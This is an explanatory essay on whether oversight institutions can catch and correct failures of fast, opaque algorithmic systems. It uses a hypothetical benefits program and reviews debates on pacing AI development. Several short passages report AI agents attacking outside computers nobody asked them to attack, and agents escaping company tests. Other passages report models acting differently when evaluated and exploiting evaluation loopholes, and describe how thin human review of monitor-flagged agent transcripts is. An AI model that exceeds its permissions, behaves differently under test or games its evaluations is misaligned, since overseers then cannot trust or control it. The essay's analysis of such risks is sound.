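# Can Institutions That Detect and Correct Failures Keep Pace with Fast, Opaque Algorithmic Systems?

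## What correcting a failure involves, and what keeping pace would mean

Courts, regulators, auditors, elections, the press and scientific review exist partly to notice mistakes and correct them. A self-correcting mechanism is a procedure by which an institution finds and corrects its own mistakes, such as an appeal, an election, the replication of an experiment or an inquiry after an accident. Most of these procedures developed around decisions that people made at human speed. Governments and companies now leave many such decisions to software, which ranges from fixed formulas to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves with tools such as a browser or a command line. A deployed algorithmic system is any software in real use that makes, recommends or carries out decisions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, among others, argues that human control of AI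 depends on whether institutions can respond to problems with such systems as they emerge.

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency installs a program that decides 1,000 housing support claims a day. The program treats a missing payslip as hidden income, so it refuses 50 valid claims a day.

A signal appears within days, when refused claimants ring the helpline and a legal-aid office sees three clients with the same odd letter. Recognition comes later, because the helpline staff log the calls as ordinary complaints until somebody sees that they have a common source. Then somebody traces the cause, which means getting hold of the program's records and perhaps of the contractor who wrote it. An official with the authority to act decides to switch the program off, and a technician does so. Later the agency pays the people it refused. Finally, it may change the rule that let an untested program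 decide claims.

Correction time runs from the first wrong refusal until the wrong refusals stop, and is the sum of the time to notice, the time to decide and the time to stop. The time to decide usually includes tracing the cause, since few officials will suspend a program without evidence that it is at fault. Time to remedy runs from then until the claimants are paid. It should be measured separately because an agency can switch a program off in an afternoon and still owe arrears years later.

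Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the delay in nearly the same way. Writing about AI-driven robots and their effects on work, Liu separates an observational lag (before anyone can see the effects), an institutional lag (before anyone responds) and a distributive lag (before help reaches the people who lost out). In Liu's account, a formal review ends the institutional lag, but public statements and preliminary consultations do not. Correction time is the stricter measure, because the benefits program keeps refusing claims during the formal review. Liu also points out that an authority can respond quickly to the systems it sees but see only a small share of them. An average correction time calculated from known failures therefore probably makes the institution look faster than it is.

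Even a company with full access to its own systems can take about two months to understand a warning sign it has already seen. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe how engineers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, saw some unauthorized traffic from the company's own AI agents in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. As Rosenbacke and colleagues say, one case gives no general rate, but it does suggest that understanding a signal is harder than seeing it. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) argues that overstretched staff lengthen both the mean time to detect an incident and the mean time to respond to it, two measures used in computer security.

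### What a delay costs

The damage from a steady fault is a simple product:

wrong decisions = decisions per day × error rate × days until stopped

If a program makes 1,000 decisions a day and 5% of them are wrong, it makes 1,000 × 0.05 × 3 = 150 errors in 3 days. With the same fault, it makes 54,750 errors in 3 years, or 1,095 days.

If the contractor had been more careful and the error rate were 1%, the program would still make 10,950 wrong decisions over three years, 73 times as many as the worse program makes in three days. An accurate system that nobody watches can therefore easily do more damage than a poor one under close watch. An argument about accuracy alone leaves out how long errors continue before someone corrects them, which may matter most.

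The formula assumes that volume and error rate stay constant, but they won't if other agencies buy the same program. It also counts decisions rather than harm, so a family that loses its home counts the same as a man who gets his money a week late.

### Two senses of "fast"

A technician could shut down the benefits program on any working day, so it is not fast in a way that matters here. In the three-year version, the agency causes all of the delay. People who call a system too fast for institutions may mean either of two quite different things.

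Some algorithmic systems act faster than people can intervene, most plainly in stock trading. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) reports 18,520 extreme price movements between 2006 and 2011, with crashes that lasted less than 650 milliseconds and upward spikes that lasted less than 950. People can step in only if an unwanted change lasts long enough for them to react, and most of these don't. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) describes the same limit in years when trading was almost purely automated. Regulators can't meet often enough to catch such short crashes, so whatever stops one has to be in place before it starts.

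The other sense is that developers replace the technology faster than anyone can make rules for it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant's name for this is the pacing problem: technology changes faster than the law and the agencies that govern it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the condition as an inequality,

τ_capability < τ_response

where τ_capability is the typical interval between consequential changes to a system in use, and τ_response is the time it takes to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. If the contractor alters the benefits program every month and the agency needs six months to assess an alteration, the inequality holds. It proves less than it seems to. As the paper itself concedes, existing restrictions may already cover the new version, or the agency may decline to install it until the checks are done. The size of the change matters too: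 a monthly update that only rewords the refusal letter can safely go unexamined for years.

A system can act quickly but change slowly, or the reverse. A trading program that nobody has altered in ten years can still crash a price in half a second, while a chatbot that answers at the pace of conversation may be replaced within months.

### Three kinds of opacity

Speed would matter less if everyone could see what the software was doing. A system is opaque when those affected by it, or those in charge of it, cannot tell how it reached its result. Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in 2016, and Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses her distinction because each kind calls for a different remedy.

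The simplest kind of opacity is secrecy. The contractor treats the benefits formula as a trade secret, and a court order or a better contract would require it to disclose the formula. The second kind comes from a lack of technical literacy. The agency publishes the code, but the members of the appeals tribunal cannot read it, so they need one of the experts who can. The hardest kind is complexity that defeats even the expert. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), following Burrell, traces it to a mismatch between mathematical optimization over a very large number of dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. If the benefits program learned its own rule from millions of past claims, the tribunal could have its full code and every number in it and still be unable to tell why it refused Mrs. Jones.

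The boundaries depend on who is examining the system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) stresses that opacity depends on the user as much as on the system, and that someone who could in principle understand a model may fail in practice because it has too many connections to go through. Rost applies the same idea to whole institutions. The US Food and Drug Administration can review any one of the roughly 1,250 AI medical devices it has authorized, but reviewing all of them strains its capacity.

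The two papers disagree about how far explanation can help. The 2018 paper holds that systems built to explain themselves could address both technical illiteracy and complexity. Rost is much less hopeful about the most capable recent models. Some of them detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently, so an evaluator with full access may still not know what the model will do in ordinary use. Rost is better placed to judge this point because the 2018 paper predates these models. Rost's broader classification of opacity is more tentative, since it rests on one analyst's reading of six cases and is offered as a hypothesis.

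Opacity slows some stages of correction more than others, though. Rost observes that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the system works inside. The head of the benefits agency can order one knowing only that far too many refusals are overturned on appeal. Opacity causes more delay earlier, in noticing and tracing the failure, and again at the end, in repairing the harm. After three years the agency has 1,095,000 decisions on file and has to find the 54,750 bad ones before it can pay anybody back.

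### Three tests of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" could mean three separate things: that an institution stops a failure before the harm becomes irreversible, before a new version replaces the system, or before the errors exceed the capacity to repair them.

The irreversibility test is the most demanding. Rosenbacke and colleagues count something as control only if people can intervene while the outcome can still change, so for an irreversible decision they must intervene beforehand. Housing support arrears can be paid at any time, but the payment may not recover a home that has already been lost. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, a study of military software, explains that opacity reduces understanding, volume and tempo reduce the time to think, and irreversibility reduces the capacity to intervene, so remedies for the other problems, such as better explanations,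 don't help with irreversibility.

The replacement test concerns which system a correction applies to. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a supervisor who inspects a system only after its successor has arrived provides formal governance without effective control. They want AI companies to publish how long each new generation of models takes to build and how long it takes to check, though they don't claim that checking must be faster. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or releases a new generation before anyone has adequately assessed what went wrong in the last. A late finding can still have some value if the new version inherits the old fault.

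The repair test is whether an institution can correct failures as fast as the system produces them. Suppose the program wrongly refuses 50 claimants a day, all of them appeal, and the appeals office can rehear 30 cases a day. The backlog grows by 20 cases a day and reaches 21,900 after three years. Even if the program is then switched off, the office needs another two years to clear the backlog.

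The volume of activity also limits how much people can check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures that the AI developer Anthropic has published about its internal agents. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week as potentially harmful, and people review about 50, or one in 2,000. A flagged transcript may not contain a failure, and software filters the flags before a person sees any, so the ratio cannot show how many real problems are missed. It does show how little of the checking people still do themselves. If the filter consistently misses some kind of problem, 50 transcripts a week give reviewers little evidence for detecting that.

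An institution can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the agency stops the program after three days. Its appeals office clears the 150 errors in five working days, before any new version appears, but a landlord may have evicted one of the claimants on the second day. Suppose instead that the law bars evictions during an appeal and the same program runs unaltered for three years. Most of the harm is still reversible and the version is still current when the agency acts, but the appeals office has more cases than it can handle. Or suppose the contractor ships a new version every month and each investigation takes six weeks. The office may repay every claimant promptly and still never finish examining a program before the next version replaces it.

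### Government as steering

Well before such software existed, the political scientist Karl Deutsch described governing as a kind of steering in *The Nerves of Government* (1963), noting that the word "government" goes back to a Greek root for the steersman's art. A steersman compares where the ship is with where it should be, corrects the course, and looks again. Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, sketches a model of the US Congress on this basis and quotes Deutsch's account of four quantities that decide whether such a process reaches its goal.

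| Quantity | Deutsch's meaning | For a regulator of benefits programs | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | How far and how fast the target moves | How many agencies adopt such programs, and how often contractors alter them | Lowers it |
| Lag | Time from receiving information to carrying out the matching step | Time from the first complaint on file to the switch-off | Lowers it |
| Gain | How much actual change each corrective step produces | Whether an order suspends the program or merely asks for a report | Raises it, up to a point |
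| Lead | How far ahead of the last signal the steersman can accurately predict the target's position | Trials before installation, and forecasts of what the next version will do | Raises it |

Lag is a little narrower than correction time. It starts when information arrives, whereas correction time starts with the failure itself, which may be months earlier. Some lag serves a purpose. Deutsch wanted to ask of any government how much of its delay comes from wider consultation and participation. A regulator who skips the hearings will act sooner but know less about what the claimants need.

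Gain differs from the others because more of it can make things worse. A minister who learns of the wrong refusals and suspends every automated payment in the country has made a large change, but it leaves everyone without their money. The danger grows with delay. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) uses a simple mathematical example to show how a controller that works well can become unstable when extra delay enters the loop, so that its corrections amplify the swings they should damp. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds something similar in a simulation of 240 agents that react to enforcement. With a delay of up to two time steps, at least 90% of the runs stayed stable, but between two and three steps the population tipped sharply into runaway behavior. The theory behind the simulation predicts that gentler, more gradual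 responses allow for longer delays. Agents whose behavior did not depend on enforcement stayed stable however sharp the response was. This is only a simulation, but the distinction between agents that react to enforcement and those that don't seems useful. A benefits program does not react to its regulator, but traders and AI companies do, so correcting them late and heavily carries its own risk.

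The remaining quantity, lead, is the only one a regulator can build up before anything has gone wrong. It is hard to gain because of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's harms become known only after it is no longer young and easy to change.

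## The case that institutions are falling behind, and the two conclusions drawn from it

Harari doubts that regulators can get far ahead of AI. In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, and in interviews about its themes, he says that nobody can predict in any detail what AI systems will do, so societies have to notice failures as they happen and react to them. Other writers share the worry but conclude that AI companies should develop the technology more slowly if institutions can't react fast enough.

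### Harari's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems act in ways that nobody can fully anticipate.
2. Rules written in advance will therefore miss some failures.
3. Only institutions whose staff notice failures and react to them can catch the rest.
4. Institutions do this well only if they can also find and correct their own mistakes.
5. Once AI systems are at work in every hospital, school and army, nobody can simply switch them all off.

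The first premise is close to true by definition, because Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, does not count a system as AI if people can anticipate everything it will do. His main example is social media. Companies such as Facebook and YouTube set their recommendation algorithms to increase the time people spent on the site, and the algorithms did so by spreading posts that stirred up hatred, fear and greed, which nobody at the companies had intended.

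But Harari's definition leaves out a lot of troublesome software. The benefits program that treats a missing payslip as hidden income follows exactly the rule its contractor wrote, and anyone who read that rule could have predicted the wrong refusals. Institutions miss such failures for other reasons.

The second premise also needs some care, because a rule can cover a failure that nobody foresaw. A law could suspend any benefits program once tribunals overturn a fifth of its refusals, and the people who drafted it wouldn't need to know anything about payslips. Harari himself wants at least one firm rule, a ban on bots that join human conversation without identifying themselves as AI. So he is probably best read as saying that rules alone won't be enough, which is hard to dispute.

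He also wants "living institutions", staffed by the most talented people available and equipped with the best technology, to identify dangers and react as they arise. He thinks it is a mistake to rely on the letter of the law or on a charismatic genius. He gives little detail about what such an institution could order or how quickly it would act, and his own example casts doubt on whether it would work. Social media algorithms ran for years in countries with elections, courts and a free press, and Harari thinks they have already done great damage to democracy there. He can answer that those countries lacked the specialized institutions he has in mind. That may be so, but the third premise is then only a claim that such institutions are necessary, and there is no evidence yet that they would be sufficient.

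Harari supports the fourth premise by contrasting democracies with the Soviet Union. He presents this contrast as the lesson people drew from the 20th century. The Soviet system sent information to a single center, where officials could not process it fast enough and made bad economic decisions. It had no mechanism for correcting them, so the economy worsened until it collapsed. In the United States, companies, associations and private individuals made most decisions without going through Washington, and the country could replace officials in Washington who made bad decisions. Harari adds that elections are not enough by themselves, because a government that controls the courts and the media can hold one every four years and win 90% of the vote each time.

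AI complicates this story because a central computer can process far more information than a ministry could. Harari takes seriously the hypothesis that AI will favor dictatorships for that reason. He replies that the computer will still make mistakes, and a state without independent courts or newspapers will have no way of correcting them. His reply seems sound as far as it goes, since processing more information and admitting error are different abilities. But the Soviet comparison is weak evidence. It compares one collapse with one success, in countries that differed in many other ways, and it doesn't show how long democracies took to correct their own mistakes.

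The last premise came up when the interviewer asked whether companies could just shut down a dangerous system. Harari thinks they could if the malfunction were limited to one company or one model. But he asks how anyone would have shut down the Industrial Revolution. If people discover after a couple of years that they made a big mistake, he says, they can't shut down all the world's armies and health services while they fix it.

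This premise is a problem for Harari's own solution. Noticing a failure does little good if the institution can't switch the system off. Whether it can act depends on choices that hospitals and agencies made years earlier, when they installed the software.

### Older versions of the idea

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that political thinkers should ask how to organize institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule, as they had since Plato. He valued democracy mainly because it lets citizens remove a government without bloodshed. He favored piecemeal reform for a similar reason. A government that changes one thing at a time can compare the result with what it expected and reverse the change. If it redesigns a whole society at once, it can't tell which of its changes did the harm.

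In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch applied Popper's test to policies as well as rulers. He holds that the best institutions make it easiest to detect mistakes and remove them without violence. He thinks mistakes are inevitable because nobody can foresee what people will learn later. He gives prevention and delay only a minor part in any strategy for survival, since he expects that people will eventually have to solve a problem nobody prevented. That is a reason to side with Harari over those who want a slower pace, though Deutsch was not writing about the AI of the 2020s.

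David Collingridge came closest to addressing the difficulty of switching a system off. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) is known for the Collingridge dilemma, but he also proposed a way to live with it. Because nobody can predict a technology's harms, he advised decision-makers to choose technologies that people can monitor cheaply and change quickly, and whose mistakes they can withstand. An agency that took his advice would ask its contractor how accurate the benefits program is and how long it would take to go back to deciding claims by hand. If the agency has dismissed its caseworkers, it can't switch off the program without stopping payments.

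### The argument from speed

Unlike the preceding arguments, Marchant's pacing problem depends on AI changing quickly. When he set it out in 2011, he described societies facing wave after wave of technical change, and his examples included robotics and biotechnology. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, he argues against responding with statutes meant to last 20 years, because legislators would be writing about technology they don't yet understand and the statutes would be obsolete in six months. He wants more adaptive governance, in which companies, think tanks and academics share the work with regulators.

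The draft of the European Union's AI Act went out of date before it became law. Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) recounts that the European Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI systems designed for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI, meaning models usable for many tasks. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, which had taken Facebook four and a half years. Negotiators were still fighting over how to treat general-purpose models in the last weeks of talks in December 2023. The episode may also offer some comfort, because the slow process gave negotiators a chance to add what was missing.

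More recent figures support this case. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks comes slowly, so policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. They think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current pace or speed up dramatically.

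Legislation looks very slow by comparison. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thinks that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

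William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take the idea furthest. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they consider what would happen if AI compressed a century's worth of technological progress, and the challenges it brings, into less than a decade. At that rate, a government elected for four years would live through at least 40 years of change before voters could replace it, as if a cabinet that took office in 1925 had stayed until 1965. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that decision-makers in 1925 could not have foreseen what was coming, so they recommend preparing now and being ready to change course. All this depends on AI speeding up research that much. Critics who think new technology spreads slowly into use would expect institutions to have much more time.

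#### When use keeps growing

Even if AI itself stood still, growing use would make delay more expensive. If use doubles every *d* days, the formula for a steady fault becomes, over *T* days,

wrong decisions = N × e × (d ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

where N is the number of decisions per day at the start, e is the error rate, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The table applies it to the benefits program, starting from the same 1,000 decisions a day and 5% error rate.

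| Program stopped after | Errors with steady use | Errors if use doubles every four months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6,100 | 8,800 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 18,250 | 61,400 | 3.4 |
| 24 months | 36,500 | 553,000 | 15.1 |

A year's delay thus yields about 3.4 times as many errors as steady use would. Four-sevenths of those errors fall in the last four months, so an agency that stops the program after eight months instead of twelve avoids them.

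The number of claims the program decides can't keep doubling at this rate for long, because after three years it would reach 512,000 a day, far more than a housing agency could plausibly receive. The formula is most useful for the early period of rapid adoption, when an agency also has the least experience with the software.

### Faster institutions or slower development

If technology outruns oversight, governments can speed up the oversight or slow down the technology. Verfassungsblog lists both options and notes that a government could try them together. Slowing down the technology is more controversial. Politicians and industry oppose it, often calling it impossible or backward.

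Harari draws the first conclusion. Amodei more or less did too, until the summer of 2026. In his June essay, he recalled that Anthropic had supported transparency rules while waiting for more evidence, because a law written in 2023 or 2024 might well have missed the most important risks. He now wanted something like the US Federal Aviation Administration for AI, with mandatory testing by outsiders and a government power to block the release of a dangerous model.

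By September, Amodei had concluded that this would not be enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities, so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. One reason is that AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), which he believes has made progress drastically faster since roughly that summer. The other is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. If he is even roughly right, the danger could arrive before a new law is in place. But the estimate is his own judgment, and he offers no calculation for it.

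He proposes three steps:

- Every leading AI company admits outside evaluators, who have much the same access as employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
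- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The first of these would speed up oversight, since an evaluator inside the company might see a failure months before a regulator hears about it. Only the others would slow anything down. The dispute with Harari is therefore narrower than the essay's title suggests, and a pacing agreement would still need living institutions to run it.

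The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which gave Amodei his phrase, was more cautious. It came out on July 28, 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison noted 1,324 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories believe the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that the signatories asked for preparation to coordinate later and did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Someone could therefore sign the letter and still think Amodei's September proposal was premature.

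Some legislators have gone further than the letter. In their own open letter on the New York State Assembly's site (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) urged the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately. They said coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, so they evidently did not expect their own laws to suffice.

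In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable.

The growth formula gives a rough way to compare the two approaches. If the agency halves its delay from twelve months to six while use doubles every four months, the program makes about 16,000 errors instead of 61,400. If the agency still takes twelve months but growth is half as fast, so that use doubles every eight months, the program makes about 32,100. In this model, halving the delay always leaves half as many errors as halving the speed of growth. That favors Harari's approach, but only for a system that stays the same while more people use it. Amodei wants to slow the growth in what AI can do, which affects how serious each failure is and whether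 anybody can reverse it, but the formula accounts for neither.

### Whether rivals would slow down too

A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among the leading American developers that progress may soon need to slow, and a belief that none of them can risk going first. This is why the letter's signatories looked to governments. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes their view that no company or country can slow things down alone.

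The obvious remedy is for the companies to agree to slow down, but US competition law is an obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such a deal as a bargain among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, may forbid. Existing exemptions protect it only in part. The companies may therefore need a new law before they can safely agree to slow down, but the reason for slowing down was that lawmaking is slow. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, grants that passing laws can take time and urges companies to set voluntary standards in parallel. But voluntary safety standards probably raise fewer legal problems than a joint limit on the rate of progress.

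Even if all the American companies agreed to slow down, China might not. The first reactions were not promising. President Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, called the American executives' proposal a coordinated attempt to blunt China's advance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The *China Daily* article also favored cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone.

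ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the most detailed reply. Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models, for example by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The top American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months, but one estimate is that distillation removes about half of that lead. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

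That is a good argument about delayed releases. But as the analysis acknowledges, delaying a release doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the company, so it isn't pacing in Amodei's sense. Musk offered a similar compromise. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he expects research to continue at its usual speed while companies withhold some new capabilities from the public. Delaying releases would protect the public from a dangerous product but would do nothing about agents that escape from a company's own tests, which is the kind of incident that changed Amodei's mind.

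The same analysis expects that real pacing, such as limits on computing power or on the use of AI to automate AI research, would take away a chunk of the United States' lead but not all of it. An earlier essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, put the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold, worth one to two years, and judged that safety rules would reduce that lead too little to matter. That is persuasive for testing requirements but less so for a slowdown on Amodei's scale, because he hopes to gain "an extra year or two", about as long as the whole lead. Much depends on how far China would slow down without American advances to copy, and estimates of that vary considerably.

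Verification is harder still. In The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the policy writer Aditya Sinha recalls that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count. Nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, because a data center where a model is training its successor looks just like one where it is answering users' questions. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, raises the more basic difficulty that nobody can measure where the frontier is. Outside evaluators could help at companies that let them in, but not at a foreign company that refuses.

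### The price of going slower

Amodei knows from experience how delay can harm people, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, every year of delay would also harm people, even if nobody could identify them. He responds that he wants a slower pace, not a halt, and that progress "will still seem fast".

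How many cures an AI slowdown would postpone depends on where the bottleneck is. Amodei wrote in his June essay that a drug candidate usually takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, and he expected AI-designed drugs to overwhelm the system. If the agencies have a long queue, a drug that joins it a year later may reach patients at about the same time, because the agencies were busy with other drugs. If there is no queue and the years are spent on trials that need that long, a drug that starts a year later reaches patients a year later. So slowing AI would probably delay cures most if drug regulators have reformed themselves as Amodei wants.

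Critics also suspect that established companies would gain from a slower race. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies that can't afford to comply, which would benefit Anthropic and its largest rivals. Sinha adds that a certification scheme tends to lock in the ranking of companies at the time it starts. He also raises an objection to this theory, which is that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, and companies don't usually capture an authority that is punishing them. The objection is fairly weak, because the Pentagon would not necessarily run the scheme.

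A better-founded worry is that evaluators may hesitate to recommend a stop when they have a lot of money at stake. Amodei cites bank supervision as his precedent, but Sinha points out that bank examiners work for the supervisor, not the bank. Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative.

### Whether anyone would use the time

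Amodei opposed earlier calls to slow down because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. He thinks that studying AI models in 2023 to learn about dangerous agents would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the relevant faults, so researchers now have something to work on. He would use the time to research how to align AI with human values, study what happens inside models, and test them more thoroughly.

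Nearly all of these are jobs for AI companies. He does say society needs time to deliberate about how it uses the technology, but slower progress at the frontier won't by itself give a regulator more staff or a court more experts. It could even reduce the pressure on them to act. Suppose growth in the use of the benefits program slows by half, and the agency responds by taking two years to act instead of one. The growth formula then gives about 122,900 errors, twice as many as if growth had not slowed and the agency had acted within one year.

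One reply is to tie the slowdown to results instead of dates. Amodei defines pacing as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this. The state lawmakers want the companies to cooperate until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities. A company that wasted the time would then have to wait longer. But someone has to judge when the work is done. Some models already behave differently when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than they used to, so an evaluator who relies on test results could let a company go ahead too soon.

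## The case that the gap is overstated

The growth formula assumed that use of the benefits program doubles every four months. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, doubt that AI spreads anywhere near that fast into work where mistakes can do serious harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its main effects on the economy and society to take decades. If they are right, institutions have much longer to respond than one might infer from new models' test scores. Some lawyers and policy analysts add that existing law covers most of what AI does, and that waiting to legislate often produces better laws.

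### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technical change into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as a better language model, and innovation turns it into a product. Adoption is one person's or company's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through society. Jotwell, where legal scholars review each other's work, gives an example from law. A company builds a new language model, somebody uses it to improve a legal research tool, and then somebody has to persuade large numbers of law firms to use the tool. A model can set a record on a test before any of the later stages begin.

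Those later steps take longest where errors can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But that took over two decades, because companies could expand testing only as quickly as safety allowed. Old habits also slow these steps. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

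Bengio and colleagues report delays of a few years rather than decades. AI systems that match doctors' diagnostic accuracy in research settings often take another three to five years to become widely used in hospitals. Programmers adopted AI coding assistants faster, within one to four years of release.

Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior in order to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old, and none used the kind of model behind chatbots. But the old techniques had spread widely, and officials were using them for serious decisions. The benefits program applies one fixed rule about payslips, so slow adoption of the newest methods would not help the people it refuses.

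Their example from medicine has a similar weakness. A tool that the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why complex models are hard to test and therefore slow to spread, but the tool was already in hospitals when it missed those cases.

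### How fast people are taking up AI

The best-known figure for rapid adoption is ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these were curious early users, and that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million a year later. They insist that "deployment is not diffusion," because a company can offer a feature to hundreds of millions of people who make little use of it. For example, ChatGPT's "thinking" models work through a problem before answering, but almost a year after they became available, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

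What happened next supports their critics, though. OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically by default, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically without a long period of user learning.

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very fast. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the wrong adopters, because the most aggressive ones set the pace and individuals often bypass their institutions. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training courses before it can install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT immediately. The group cites a 2024 study in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

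The table compares some figures from both sides. The business figures come from *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) and from Long, in *AI v. the Law*.

| Group | Evidence of light use | Evidence of heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | Generative AI accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours in August 2024 | 40% had used it within two years of the first mass-market product; personal computers reached 20% in three years |
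| Doctors | 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023 | 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, in a study from about 2024 |
| Businesses | Only a small minority of US firms had adopted AI by 2025 | 71% of survey respondents reported generative AI in at least one business function in 2024, up from 33% in 2023 |

The two figures for doctors can hardly describe the same behavior, so the surveys probably asked different people or counted different things. The business figures are easier to reconcile. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* found large firms and knowledge-intensive industries well ahead of small businesses and construction, so a survey that included many large companies would produce a much higher share. Long also repeats Microsoft's figure that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use AI agents or bots. That figure is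 weak evidence of how much they use them, since a company is included whether it runs one agent or 10,000.

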